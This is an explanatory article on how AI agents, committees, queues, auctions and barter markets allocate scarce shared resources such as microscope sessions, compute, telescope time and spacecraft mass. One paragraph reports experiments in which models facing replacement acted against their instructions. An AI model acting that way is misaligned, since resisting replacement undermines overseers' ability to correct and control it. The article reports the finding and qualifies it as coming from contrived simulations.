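# AI agents that bid and bargain for scarce shared resources on behalf of competing principals

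## What does an AI agent do when it bids for a shared resource?

Laboratories, companies and research groups often depend on resources that cannot serve all of them at once, such as clear nights on a telescope or processors in a computing cluster. For most of the history of such facilities, people have written the requests, and committees have often judged them. An AI agent that bids for a shared resource takes over the job of making requests. This software system, now usually run on a large language model, finds out what one party needs, states that need or makes an offer to whoever runs the resource, and then uses whatever share it obtains. When several parties each send an agent, the agents compete for the resource.

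Suppose a virus laboratory, a battery laboratory and a plant laboratory share one electron microscope. The microscope offers twelve half-day sessions a week, and each laboratory could use six. On Monday the virus laboratory's agent reads the group's sample log, sees that one sample will decay by Friday, and asks a researcher whether a session next week would do. The researcher says no, so the agent asks the facility for a session on Thursday. On Thursday the agent starts the imaging run and files the pictures.

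Economists call each laboratory here a *principal*, the party on whose behalf an *agent* acts. The facility is the *operator*, and its procedure for turning requests into sessions and any payments is the *allocation rule*, or mechanism. A laboratory's *valuation* is how much a given share of the microscope is worth to it. Valuations need not be sums of money, and they rarely add up session by session. For example, Thursday may be worth a great deal to the virus laboratory and the following Monday nothing.

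The operator sees only what the agents send, not their true valuations, so an agent can get more by *misreporting*, which means stating a need or valuation other than the true one. Suppose the operator divides the twelve sessions in proportion to what each laboratory says it needs. If all three say six, each gets four. If the battery laboratory's agent says twelve while the others still say six, the requests add up to twenty-four, and the battery laboratory gets the six sessions it wanted while the other two get three each. The others will notice, and once all three say twelve, each is back to four sessions and the operator can no longer tell from the requests who needs the microscope most.

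One remedy is to charge for microscope time. The operator can give each laboratory 100 *credits* a month, artificial money that buys only microscope time, and award each session to the highest bidder. The battery laboratory may still exaggerate its need, but if it wins Tuesday's session with a bid of 60, it has 40 credits left for the rest of the month. This discourages careless overclaiming but does not make the rule strategyproof, which would mean that no participant could gain by misreporting, whatever the others did.

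### Rivals, and one's own agent

The inflated request helps the battery laboratory by taking time from the other two. A different problem can arise within a single laboratory. Suppose the plant laboratory's samples take three hours to cool, so it needs two whole days and has little use for four separate mornings. Its agent, which hasn't learned this, bids sincerely for four mornings and wins them. The laboratory then gets almost nothing out of its week, even though no rival cheated.

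*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses this second gap with two ideas from microeconomics. Hidden information (adverse selection) means that the agent knows something about itself that the principal did not know when it delegated the task. Hidden action (moral hazard) means that the principal cannot watch what the agent does afterwards. *Agency loss* is the difference between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets. The paper's main case is a supervising AI model that hands subtasks to other models, but it also applies the analysis to people who delegate to models. A language model has seen documents that its principal has not, nobody can yet determine its reasons from its billions of numerical parameters, and it may compose its explanation for a choice afterwards.

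Rauba and colleagues also argue that agents may develop goals of their own, and they cite experiments in which models that faced replacement acted against their instructions. Those experiments were simulations with a conflict built in, and it is hard to say how much they imply about an agent booking microscope time. An agent with no goals of its own can still fail to bid for what its principal wants. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economists' survey of AI agents as market participants by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes two ordinary causes. The principal may be unable to state its preferences fully or consistently, or the agent may misread the ones it was given.

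The textbook remedy for a human agent who shirks is to pay for results. This has little effect on an AI agent because, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, it gets no satisfaction from money. The principal has to rely instead on testing the agent before delegating, checking on it afterwards, and training it on outcomes.

An operator may be unable to tell a deliberately inflated request from a mistaken one. If the battery laboratory's agent requests twelve sessions, the laboratory may have told it to request as many as it could, or the agent may have counted the same experiment twice. A better allocation rule can remove the incentive to inflate requests, but it won't prevent double counting, because the agent would make the same mistake under any rule.

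### Microscope sessions, processor hours and bandwidth

How much damage a bad bid does depends on the resource. Facility time comes in blocks that can't usefully be divided. Someone has to load and cool the sample and align the beam before taking the first picture, so half a session is worth much less than half as much as a full one, and an interrupted run may be worth nothing. The operator therefore allocates a few large blocks well in advance. Laboratories also want combinations of sessions, which makes their valuations awkward to write down. Twelve sessions can form 4,095 different combinations, and the plant laboratory doesn't value two adjacent half-days at twice the value of one.

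Compute, meaning processing power, divides far more easily, though the number of users who can share it depends on what they are doing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) uses a simplified model to estimate how many users can share a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running a large open-weight language model. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, about 870 users can share the rack before adding another slows the others down without raising total output. With requests of 25,000 tokens, the number falls to 130. Some work can also be interrupted. A training run that saves its state regularly can stop at noon and resume at midnight, but a reply to a waiting customer can't be delayed like that.

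Processor hours are also not all alike. Elon Musk said in late November that rental prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs (the processors that run most AI) or fewer, but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has a financial interest because his company rents out such clusters, but the pattern makes technical sense. The processors in a large training run exchange data constantly, so ten separate clusters of a thousand are a poor substitute for one of ten thousand.

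Bandwidth, the capacity of a network link or radio channel to carry data, is at the opposite extreme from microscope time. An operator can split it almost as finely as it likes and reassign it in a fraction of a second, with no equipment to cool or align. A mistaken bid does little harm because the next round follows at once. But people cannot take part at that speed, so a bandwidth agent must act on what it already knows, whereas a microscope agent has days to ask its laboratory a question.

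### Why anyone would delegate this

Bidding well takes attention that scientists need for other work. Someone has to track what the laboratory needs this week, guess how busy the microscope will be, and decide whether to spend 60 credits on a Thursday slot or save them for a deadline next month. The laboratory's needs may change by the hour, for example when an experiment fails and frees a slot.

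Shahidi and colleagues start from the observation that demand for agents is "derived demand", meaning that people want the outcome rather than the agent itself. People will delegate when the agent decides better than they would, and also when it decides about as well, or somewhat worse, with a small fraction of the effort. The second case matters for shared resources because a laboratory could sensibly keep an agent that bids a little worse than its best researcher if the agent saves that researcher time.

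The survey's title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market shape how firms organise themselves. Those costs include learning prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side delivers, and renting processors involves many of them. *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) counts more than 300 providers of GPU capacity, each with its own hardware and minimum commitment. A team that wants 128 chips for six weeks has to negotiate with several of them. An agent could approach all 300 at once and keep negotiating for weeks, since this takes only computation.

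Agents might also make better allocation rules practical. Economists have long known of procedures that match people to places well but require each participant to rank every option, and few people will rank thousands of options. An agent that has learned a laboratory's needs could fill in the form with 4,095 rows, though only trials with real principals can show how far to trust its answers. Shahidi and colleagues expect delegation to work best where preferences are simple. In their housing example, a seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, and small errors about each can compound. A laboratory choosing microscope sessions looks more like the buyer.

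Agents can also cause congestion for everyone else. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive more applications than they can handle, and the survey predicts the same problem wherever agents make requests easy. The microscope's operator would have this problem as soon as three agents began revising their requests every few minutes. It also matters who supplies the agent. A laboratory's own agent is more likely to follow the laboratory's wishes, while one provided by the operator will know the booking system better but may steer its user towards whatever suits the operator.

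### Who gets compute in late 2026

These problems are most pressing for compute, which is now rationed in several ways at once. Much wholesale compute never reaches an open market. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that contracts of up to five years tied up almost all new chips for most of 2026, while rentals of under three years nearly stopped. The big AI laboratories and cloud companies could raise the money for long commitments, but smaller buyers mostly could not. Then in November rents on Nvidia's top chips fell by 10 percent, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts, as new supply came up for rent. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers were meanwhile describing start-ups with more capacity than they could use,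 which suggests that human principals also misjudge their own needs.

Analysts disagree about whether the shortage is ending. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, but warned that its measures of demand were rough. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the analyst Benedict Evans called the situation temporary. He attributed the crunch of early 2026 to a single use, software development, and noted that a trillion dollars or more of data centres were on the way. November's prices lend his view some support. But chips still have to be allocated when they get cheaper, because timing matters. Buyers can now reserve 20,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips from February 2027, 华尔街见闻 reports, while Musk is asking for GB300s that are already switched on.

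People who use AI models rather than rent chips mostly encounter two other ways of allocating computing power, a posted price per token and a rate limit, which caps use within a period. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing, explains the caps in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A subscriber who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so a flat monthly fee cannot cover unlimited use. Companies could raise prices instead, but he thinks they prefer to limit everyone so that everyone gets some. In March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were hitting their five-hour limits within 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their limits faster at peak hours.

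These caps change often. In August Anthropic announced a permanent 25 percent rise in the weekly limits of its coding tool, to replace a temporary 50 percent rise. Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted the notice, had to read it several times before he realised it meant a 17 percent cut. At the end of October the company removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its $200-a-month plan but left weekly allowances unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). The cheaper plans kept the five-hour cap, and OpenAI doubled the allowances on several of its own plans the same week, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！* (2026). Rate limits don't depend on how much a subscriber values the resource. Within a plan, a subscriber with a deadline tonight has the same limit as one who is idly experimenting, and can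 signal urgency only by buying a more expensive plan. University clusters commonly use queues, in which scheduling software orders jobs by waiting time, past use and priority.

Auctions of computing time come closest to the microscope example, and they are new. On its own page, *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026), the seller Computable invited sealed bids until July 31 for groups of processors, sold by the week from August to January. Each bid named a number of machines, the weeks and a price. Winners would pay what they had bid, and the earlier of two equal bids would win. Computable promised to publish the clearing prices and offered to buy back hours that winners did not need. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that the head of Hyperbolic, a computing marketplace, has proposed a market for unused reservations. It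 also reports that the exchange operator CME has proposed contracts that would let buyers insure against price rises, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or one processor for a month.

Some AI agents already obtain shared resources without bidding for them. A coding agent requests compute from a provider's servers at every step of its work, on its user's account. Scientific American reported that in spring 2026 Anthropic stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions because their demand was so heavy. Websites face a similar load from agents that read their pages, and Shahidi and colleagues describe a feature from Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, that lets site owners charge agents for each visit. In these cases the agent spends an allowance or accepts a posted price, so it does not have to work out what the next hour of processing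 is worth to its principal or what a rival's agent might offer for it.

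## How do scientific facilities decide who gets time?

Most observatories allocate observing time by peer review rather than selling it. Astronomers write proposals explaining what they want to observe and why, and other astronomers choose the best ones. The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), whose science operations are run by the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore, draws the most proposals. STScI issued its fifth yearly call for JWST proposals on August 1, 2025, with a deadline of October 15. It received 2,930, according to its *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, and disqualified 75 for breaking rules on length, format, policy or anonymity. Proposals must be anonymous so that reviewers judge the science without knowing who is asking.

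A *time allocation committee* of scientists from around the world judged the rest. According to STScI's published calendar, the committee's specialist panels met in the first week of February 2026, an executive committee met the following week, and the director reviewed their recommendations on March 5. STScI (2026) announced the result on March 13, and observations began on July 1, eleven months after the call. Of 2,568 requests for new observations, 225 succeeded, or about one in eleven.

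Besides judging merit, the institute divides the hours among project sizes in advance. For the sixth cycle, STScI expects about 1,000 hours to go to very small proposals, 2,300 to small ones, 3,000 to medium ones and 1,400 to the largest, according to its *JWST New Features and Updates*. International agreements also guarantee at least 15 percent of the telescope's time over its lifetime to scientists in member states of the European Space Agency and at least 5 percent to scientists in Canada. According to STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, the normal selection process is meeting both minimums.

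Facilities award some time without committee review. Astronomers who build an instrument for a telescope often receive *guaranteed time* on it in return. Directors also reserve *discretionary time* for observations that cannot wait for the next call for proposals. Mason, Côté and colleagues (2014) reported in *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* that Gemini, which has one telescope in Hawaii and one in Chile, was getting many requests for discretionary time that were not really urgent, risky or of high impact.

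Approval doesn't fix a date either. Under STScI's *HST Proposal Submission Policies*, a programme that wins time on the Hubble Space Telescope isn't fully approved until its team submits complete details of the observations in a second phase. At ground-based telescopes, the weather can prevent facilities from following the ranking. Mason and colleagues worked through an example with three nights a month, which leave 23 usable hours after expected weather losses, only four and a half of them with the sharpest images. If two highly ranked proposals each need four of those sharpest hours, one must drop out, and its place goes to the next proposal on the list that can use worse conditions.

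Demand has reached record levels at several observatories. For JWST's sixth cycle, astronomers submitted 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, with 7,700 available, a ratio of 18 to 1, according to STScI's news page *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. The ratio for Hubble this spring was about 7.5 to 1, according to STScI. ALMA, an array of 66 radio dishes in Chile, received a record 1,843 proposals requesting more than 37,000 hours on its main array, according to ESO's *Record Number of Proposals Submitted for ALMA Cycle 13* (2026). It has roughly 4,300 hours available a year.

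Reviewers mostly can't tell a good proposal from a slightly better one, which matters a lot at such ratios. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) analysed 160,000 reviews from 13 yearly cycles. When two panel members independently scored the same two proposals, they put them in the same order about 56 or 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Discussion raised the figure to between 63 and 71 percent.

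### Applicants who judge each other

Reading the proposals had become a burden long before submissions reached their present records. In 2009 the European Southern Observatory (ESO) gave the astronomer Michael Merrifield three weeks to grade 113 of them. At twenty minutes each, that is a full working week before the panel meets. He and the mathematician Donald Saari suspected a vicious circle in which overworked reviewers make the outcome more random, so applicants submit more proposals, as one might buy more lottery tickets, and reviewers then have even more to read.

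*Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposed a remedy now called *distributed peer review*. Each applicant receives a handful of rival proposals from the same subfield and must rank them by a deadline or be disqualified. A computer then combines the rankings with a Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. If everyone ranks eight proposals, a first place earns seven points, a second place six, and a last place none, and the totals give the overall order.

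The unusual part comes next. Reviewers are told to rank the proposals as they think the *community* would, whatever they prefer themselves, and those who predict well see their own proposals move up the list. Merrifield and Saari's score for a reviewer who ranks *m* proposals is

Q = 1 − D / ⌊m²/2⌋

where D adds up how many places each proposal stands from its position in the combined order, and the brackets mean rounding down. Take four proposals that the community ranks A, B, C, D. A reviewer who answers B, A, C, D has two proposals one place off, so D is 2 and Q is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. A reviewer who answers D, C, B, A scores zero. The paper suggests moving applicants up if they score above 0.6 and down if they score below 0.3, by at most about ten places in a list of 100. Its simulated referees could not tell apart proposals within ten places of each other, so a shift of that size would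 stay within the noise.

The reward exists because applicants judge their own competitors. Without it, someone with a good proposal gains by ranking the other good ones last. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, tested the idea when the US National Science Foundation was about to try a version of it on research grants. They simulated 25 applicants who each reviewed seven proposals, with funding for the top 15 percent and a bonus worth at most two places in the final ranking. Submitting a reversed ranking could improve a borderline applicant's odds of funding by as much as 30 percent without the bonus, but cut them by about 8 percent with it.

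That is a success against a crude lie, but Naghizadeh and Liu did not show that honesty is a reviewer's best strategy. A more careful liar does well under Merrifield and Saari's formula. Suppose a reviewer knows exactly how the community will rank seven proposals and reports that order, except for moving the strongest rival from first place to fourth. That proposal is three places off and three others are one place off, so Q is 1 − 6/24, or 0.75 again. The rival loses three points, and the reviewer still qualifies for the reward.

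Applicants can gain even more when friends review their proposals. In one of Naghizadeh and Liu's simulations, an applicant assigned to review a friend's proposal ranked it first and reversed the order of the rest. The friend's chance of funding rose by nearly 30 percent, while the reviewer's own chance fell by 0.3 percent. A group could submit a hopeless proposal just to get another vote.

The scheme can also penalise honest reviewers who know something the others don't. Critics compared it to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants win by picking the faces that most other entrants pick. Suppose one reviewer remembers that the proposed observation was already made in 1982. If the other reviewers don't know this, they will rank the proposal highly, and the one who correctly ranks it last will lose places. Merrifield and Saari worried that reviewers would avoid long shots,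 and hoped to prevent this by telling everyone to favour exciting speculative work. That instruction helps only if each reviewer expects the others to follow it.

Observatories have adopted the practice of having applicants review each other's proposals, but not the reward for matching the consensus. When Gemini tried the method with a few Canadian volunteers in 2014, six of the seven who gave feedback opposed marking down applicants whose rankings differed from the group's. They feared that this would punish beginners and people who sincerely disagreed. ALMA has used distributed review for most proposals since 2021 and for nearly all since 2022. It rejects the proposal of any team that doesn't submit its ten reviews, but it combines the rankings without rewarding reviewers for agreeing. ALMA's record is therefore good evidence about requiring applicants to review, but it provides almost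 no evidence about rewarding them for predicting the consensus.

At the ALMA telescope, about 1,100 reviewers now do the work that about 150 panel members used to do. Carpenter and Corvillón found that the broad pattern of winners hardly changed, and the top 15 percent of proposals covered 87 percent of the submitted research topics under both systems. Reviewers often disagree sharply, and 26 percent of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers. But panel members disagreed almost as much before they met, and discussion removed only part of that disagreement. The comparison is weakened because ALMA began fully hiding applicants' names at the same time as it dropped the panels. It also can't show whether either system picks the better science.

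The written comments are a bigger problem. Reviewers who read a sample of each other's comments rated 10 percent as low quality. Each applicant gets ten reviews, so about 65 percent can expect at least one bad review. Reviewers may revise their rankings after reading what the others wrote, but they changed only 6.5 percent of them. ALMA's scientific advisers, ASAC (2026), have recommended considering making this second stage compulsory. JWST may adopt a system like ALMA's, as STScI has warned lead applicants in the sixth cycle that they may have to review proposals in the seventh or find a colleague who will.

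### Supercomputers: a grant of hours, then a queue

Large computing centres first allocate time much as observatories do. A research group applies for a number of processor-hours, reviewers compare the applications, and the centre approves some of them. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme allocates time on the department's largest machines this way every year. The grant sets how many hours a group gets, but a queue determines when the group can use them.

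For each run, or *job*, a user tells the scheduling software how many processors the job needs and for how long. A common formula bases a job's priority on its waiting time, its size, the group's recent use, and any special status the centre has granted. The job with the highest priority runs next, though it often has to wait until enough processors are free.

While a large job waits to start, the software runs smaller jobs on idle parts of the machine, which is called *backfilling*. Suppose the next job needs the whole machine and can start at 6 p.m., and a tenth of the machine is idle at 2 p.m. A small job with a stated run time of three hours can start immediately because it will be off the machine by 5 p.m. One with a stated run time of five hours has to wait, even if it would finish in two.

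So users who overstate a job's run time wait longer. They overstate anyway, partly because the software kills any job that reaches its time limit, sometimes with the loss of everything it has computed. In an experiment at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, described in *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) removed that threat and offered a reward for accuracy. About half of the users then gave a better estimate, but average accuracy did not improve substantially. Much of the error came from users not knowing how long their programs would take, rather than from strategy.

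The harm from overestimating run times is less clear. Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001) simulated backfilling on the workloads of IBM supercomputers and found, to their surprise, that it worked better when users overestimated by a substantial factor. Jobs that end early leave gaps in the schedule that short jobs can fill. A user who pads an estimate may still lose out to one who estimates tightly.

### Why ask for less?

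Shares have no price when a manager or a committee hands them out directly. Wessen and Porter's *Bidding your way to the Launch Pad* describes this process on NASA's space missions, where instrument teams compete for a spacecraft's power, mass and data storage. The teams know there isn't enough for anyone to get the full amount, so they all ask for more than they need. The manager cannot check most of the claims and tends to cut all of them alike. A team that dislikes its share then appeals to the manager's manager, which takes a few slides and leaves the team no worse off if it fails. Wessen and Porter say committees of users do no better, because the members argue until the deadline and the most forceful then impose a solution.

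As with the shared microscope, teams benefit from asking for more time than they need. If the manager trims every request by a third, a team that needs 90 hours gets them by asking for 135. A sceptical manager may notice the padding and cut the request to what seems reasonable, but the team is then no worse off than if it had been honest, unless the manager remembers the padding next year.

Hubble's review committee generally accepts or rejects a proposal whole, so *HST Proposal Categories*, from the telescope's operator, STScI, urges astronomers to request the number of orbits they actually need. Applicants who expect no cut have no reason to inflate their requests to offset one, but they may still be tempted to add a few orbits for safety. The only check on that is a reviewer who thinks the science isn't worth the time.

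Under distributed review, a team's reviewing workload depends on how many proposals it submits, not on how much time it requests. At ALMA, a team owes ten reviews for each proposal, whether it asks for five hours or fifty. Merrifield and Saari expected this duty to discourage people from sending in many proposals. The number at ALMA did stay within 8 percent of a constant level from 2015 to 2025, although it had levelled off well before the duty began. But the median request nearly tripled between 2016 and 2025, and the number of accepted projects fell from about 420 a year to about 250. These changes can't fairly be attributed to exaggeration, because ALMA was encouraging astronomers to propose more ambitious projects, but the reviewing duty gave teams no reason to request less time.

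Wessen and Porter propose giving users a budget of tokens, much like the microscope's credits. Instrument teams on the Cassini mission to Saturn traded their allotments, and users of Mirage, a shared test bed for sensor networks, bid for time in an auction.

### Proposals that take an afternoon

The effort of writing a proposal has always limited what people submit. If a proposal takes two weeks to write and has a one in eleven chance of success, most people will submit only an idea they believe in. Language models cut the two weeks to perhaps an afternoon, which makes the second-best idea worth submitting too.

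Research funders already seem to be affected by this. Applications to twelve of them rose by 57 percent on average between 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2025, according to an analysis by the Research on Research Institute (Times Higher Education, *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, 2026). Applications for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142 percent. The proposals may also be getting more alike. A study of 5,700 confidential US grant applications and 131,000 awards linked language model use to less original ideas that often repeat earlier projects (Times Higher Education, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, 2026).

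The case is weaker for telescopes. JWST has received more proposals in every cycle since the first, which drew 1,173, and Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak* links the growth to astronomers' increasing familiarity with the telescope's capabilities. When Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat surveyed users of ESO's telescopes, some 20 to 30 percent of the 827 respondents said they used language models to prepare proposals, and about 3 percent said they used them to review proposals. That is a lot of AI-assisted writing, but the survey doesn't show how many proposals would not have been written without language models.

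Observatories have so far regulated the use of AI rather than banned it. ALMA lets applicants use it and holds them responsible for the content. STScI requires JWST applicants to disclose the AI program, version and purpose, and disqualifies those who hide their use of AI or cite papers that don't exist. It may also reject proposals with nearly the same team, goals and targets. Submitting such proposals is the obvious way to exploit how easy AI makes writing. Reviewers may not upload proposals to AI tools, because that would breach confidentiality. The disclosure rule depends largely on applicants' honesty, and none of these rules limits how many different proposals a team can send.

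arXiv, the server on which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals publish them, did set a limit. Its moderators' time is the scarce resource there. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv announced a cap of two papers a month for each submitter, and called it a stopgap. Submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

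The cap may have had some effect. Allowing for October's extra day, the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent from September, while doubling in two years takes about 3 percent a month. One month is too little to judge by, though. A cap on each person also doesn't limit the number of people, and it applies the same limit to a careful researcher with three good papers as to someone with thirty poor ones.

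The other way to cope is to have software read the proposals. In a British call for cybersecurity research, paid for by the national funder UKRI, AI rejected half of the applications before any person had seen them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). An experiment by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, suggests that AI reviewers may favor AI-written proposals. For each of eight research projects, a human and three language models wrote a one-page plan. Four human reviewers could tell every time which plans came from a model, and scored the human and AI plans about equally. Two newer models, acting as reviewers, scored the AI-written plans about one point higher out of five. Eight projects make a small sample, and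 the software in the British call may behave differently. But if AI reviewers generally prefer AI-written proposals, a facility that screens with AI gives applicants another reason to write with it, and the number of proposals, which led the facility to automate, will keep growing.

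## What did users do when they were given credits or shares to trade?

In the 1990s, the teams building Cassini's instruments traded mass, power and money with one another. A decade later, researchers bid credits for time on a network of wireless sensors in Berkeley, California. In both cases the users decided what a share was worth and what to give up for it, and the people in charge recorded what happened. By their account, the Cassini trading worked very well. The sensor researchers learned to use their auction, and one of them found two ways to exploit it in quick succession.

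### Kilograms, watts and dollars

Spacecraft instruments tend to need more mass, power and money than planned, so projects usually keep a reserve of each, which a manager hands out as teams run into trouble. Matson (2010), Cassini's project scientist, explains in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* why this works badly. The reserve goes to teams that declare a crisis early, and may be gone by the time a team that kept struggling asks for help. A team with a kilogram to spare has reason to hide it, because the manager might give it to another team. The manager then can't tell how much slack the project has. If the reserve looks too small for that stage of the work, the only remedy may be to cancel an instrument.

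The economist Robin Hanson (1999), who managed Cassini's market while he was a doctoral student at Caltech, made a similar complaint in a mailing-list message. He wrote that whatever remains of a reserve at the last minute goes to the teams that can show how desperate they are, so teams aren't rewarded for managing carefully. On Cassini, it was also hard to find someone impartial to judge whether a team really needed two more kilograms, because for about six of the instruments, all the world's experts already belonged to the competing teams.

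Cassini's managers therefore gave away the whole reserve at the start. They negotiated a contract with each team, had experts check that the team could deliver, and divided a margin of about 15 percent among the teams in dollars, kilograms, watts and data rate. Any instrument that arrived on time and within its allotment would fly. A team that needed more had to get it from another team. Three senior managers could veto a trade, but nobody could appeal once it had gone through.

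A spare kilogram is worth nothing to its owner after launch, so a team with one had a reason to advertise it. Often the team that wanted the kilogram had nothing the owner needed. Wessen and Porter give an example in which one team gives mass to a second, the second gives money to a third, and the third gives power to the first, although no two of them could have made a deal alone. A broker and software helped teams find trades like this among three or four teams. Teams could also lend money they didn't need that year at interest.

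Economists had tested the trading rules in the laboratory. Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1994), in *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, started from the problem that users have information the manager needs and reasons to misstate it. They found that different exchange rules produced different results, so a project that copies the general idea of trading can't assume it will get Cassini's outcome.

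Wessen and Porter report that costs for the 12 instruments on NASA's orbiter ended within 1 percent of the initial estimates, and that the instruments weighed 7 percent less than their teams had first proposed. Kosmann (2017), in *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance*, puts their cost growth at 0.9 percent and adds that every team finished on time. Matson counts 18 instruments, all of which flew, because he includes the six on Huygens, the European probe that the orbiter carried.

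In *Optimization of space system development resources*, Kosmann, Sarkani and Mazzuchi compared Cassini with 26 sets of NASA instruments whose managers had reallocated resources by expert judgement. Costs grew by an average of 74 percent in those projects, but fell by an average of 1.55 percent in Cassini and the Earth-observing satellite Terra, the only two projects that had used barter.

It is hard to say how much of this gap is due to trading. There was no second Cassini with a central reserve to compare it with, and the promise of a flight to every team that kept its contract could have held costs down under either system. The size of the gap also depends on which missions Cassini is compared with. In a conference paper with the same title, Kosmann, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2011) cited one study in which missions overran by 121 percent on average and another in which the average was 27 percent.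 Cassini did better than both averages. If its baseline included the 15 percent reserve and the other missions' baselines didn't, that accounting difference explains part of the gap, but far from all of it.

Kosmann and his colleagues also simulated the trading on a computer and checked the simulation against Cassini. They ran it for 300 imaginary sets of instruments, whose costs fell by 3.4 percent on average. These runs show how the model behaves, but they aren't evidence from real missions. Much of the testimony also comes from insiders. Porter helped design the exchange, Hanson managed it, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which was developing Cassini, paid for the research behind it. Wessen and Porter got Terra's results from a telephone conversation with the manager responsible for fitting its instruments.

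The fall in mass could mean that trading encouraged teams to build lighter instruments. It could also mean that teams had padded their first proposals, as one would expect if they were used to managers who trim every request. The exchange did nothing to prevent this, because it opened only after the managers had negotiated each team's allotment. If anything, it made padding more valuable, since teams could sell what they didn't use. The expert reviews before the contracts were the only obvious check on padding.

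### The markets NASA didn't open

Wessen and Porter recommend that users also bid tokens for their initial shares, before any trading starts. NASA considered several markets for other scarce resources, but most went no further than an experiment.

In 1991, researchers tested a market for time on the Deep Space Network, the large radio antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. Missions ask for more antenna time than is available, and engineers traditionally settled these conflicts in long rounds of meetings. According to Wessen, in *Market-Based Systems for Solving Space Exploration Resource Allocation Problems*, the market never received approval for real operations. A proposal from the late 1980s to price room for experiments on the International Space Station also failed. Wessen and Porter say that people could see how both markets might work, but thought the consequences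 of failure would be too serious. If a market for antenna time failed, a mission might be unable to contact its spacecraft at a critical moment.

Another design was for the Space Shuttle's secondary payloads, small experiments that competed for lockers, electrical power and the crew's attention. A NASA committee ranked them. Under the proposed market, each organisation within NASA would get a budget of tokens and spend them to move its experiments into a higher priority class. Software would then fill the flight class by class, choosing the combination with the most tokens. In controlled experiments, most participants did better than under NASA's ranking, some by a lot, and the few who did worse lost little.

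Even so, Wessen and Porter name only two NASA projects that had built their instruments this way, Cassini and Terra, and two planned missions that intended to. Some managers thought the time wasn't right. Other projects ended for reasons unrelated to markets, such as the loss of an earlier spacecraft or a change in the agency's priorities. Wessen and Porter also blame people who are good at getting their way under the existing system and would have to start again under a new one. They concede that it is hard to prove in advance that a market will suit a particular project, and that a manager has to judge whether volunteers in a laboratory behave like real mission teams.

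*Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, by Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, describes a further obstacle to using markets to allocate shared computers. The community has to say openly what it wants from the allocation, for example whether a newcomer's experiment should count for as much as an established group's, because somebody has to decide how many tokens each user gets, and the users will notice. A committee can leave those goals vague and argue about each case.

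### An hourly auction in Berkeley

Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley had 148 small wireless sensors, called motes, on its ceiling, and researchers elsewhere could run experiments on them. At first they booked time in advance, first come, first served, within a quota, but they all wanted the motes just before conference deadlines. On December 9, 2004, researchers from Intel, Harvard and the University of California, San Diego replaced the bookings with an auction system called Mirage. By early April, 11 projects had won 312,148 node hours (one node hour is one mote for one hour).

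In the auction described in *Mirage* (Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005), a user might offer 99 credits for any 64 motes with temperature and humidity sensors, for four hours in a row at any time in the next day. Every hour the software sorted the bids by price per node hour and went down the list, granting each request that still fitted into the next 72 hours. Winners paid what they had bid. Computer scientists call this procedure *greedy* because it takes the best-looking bid first and never goes back to see whether a different combination would have been worth more. Checking every combination could take far too long for an hourly auction.

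Most projects in Mirage started with 1,000 credits, and two from Intel's laboratory started with 2,000. Users had no way to earn credits, so Mirage used profit sharing and a savings tax to keep credits circulating. Shneidman and colleagues warn that without such measures, heavy users run out of credits while hoarders take them out of circulation.

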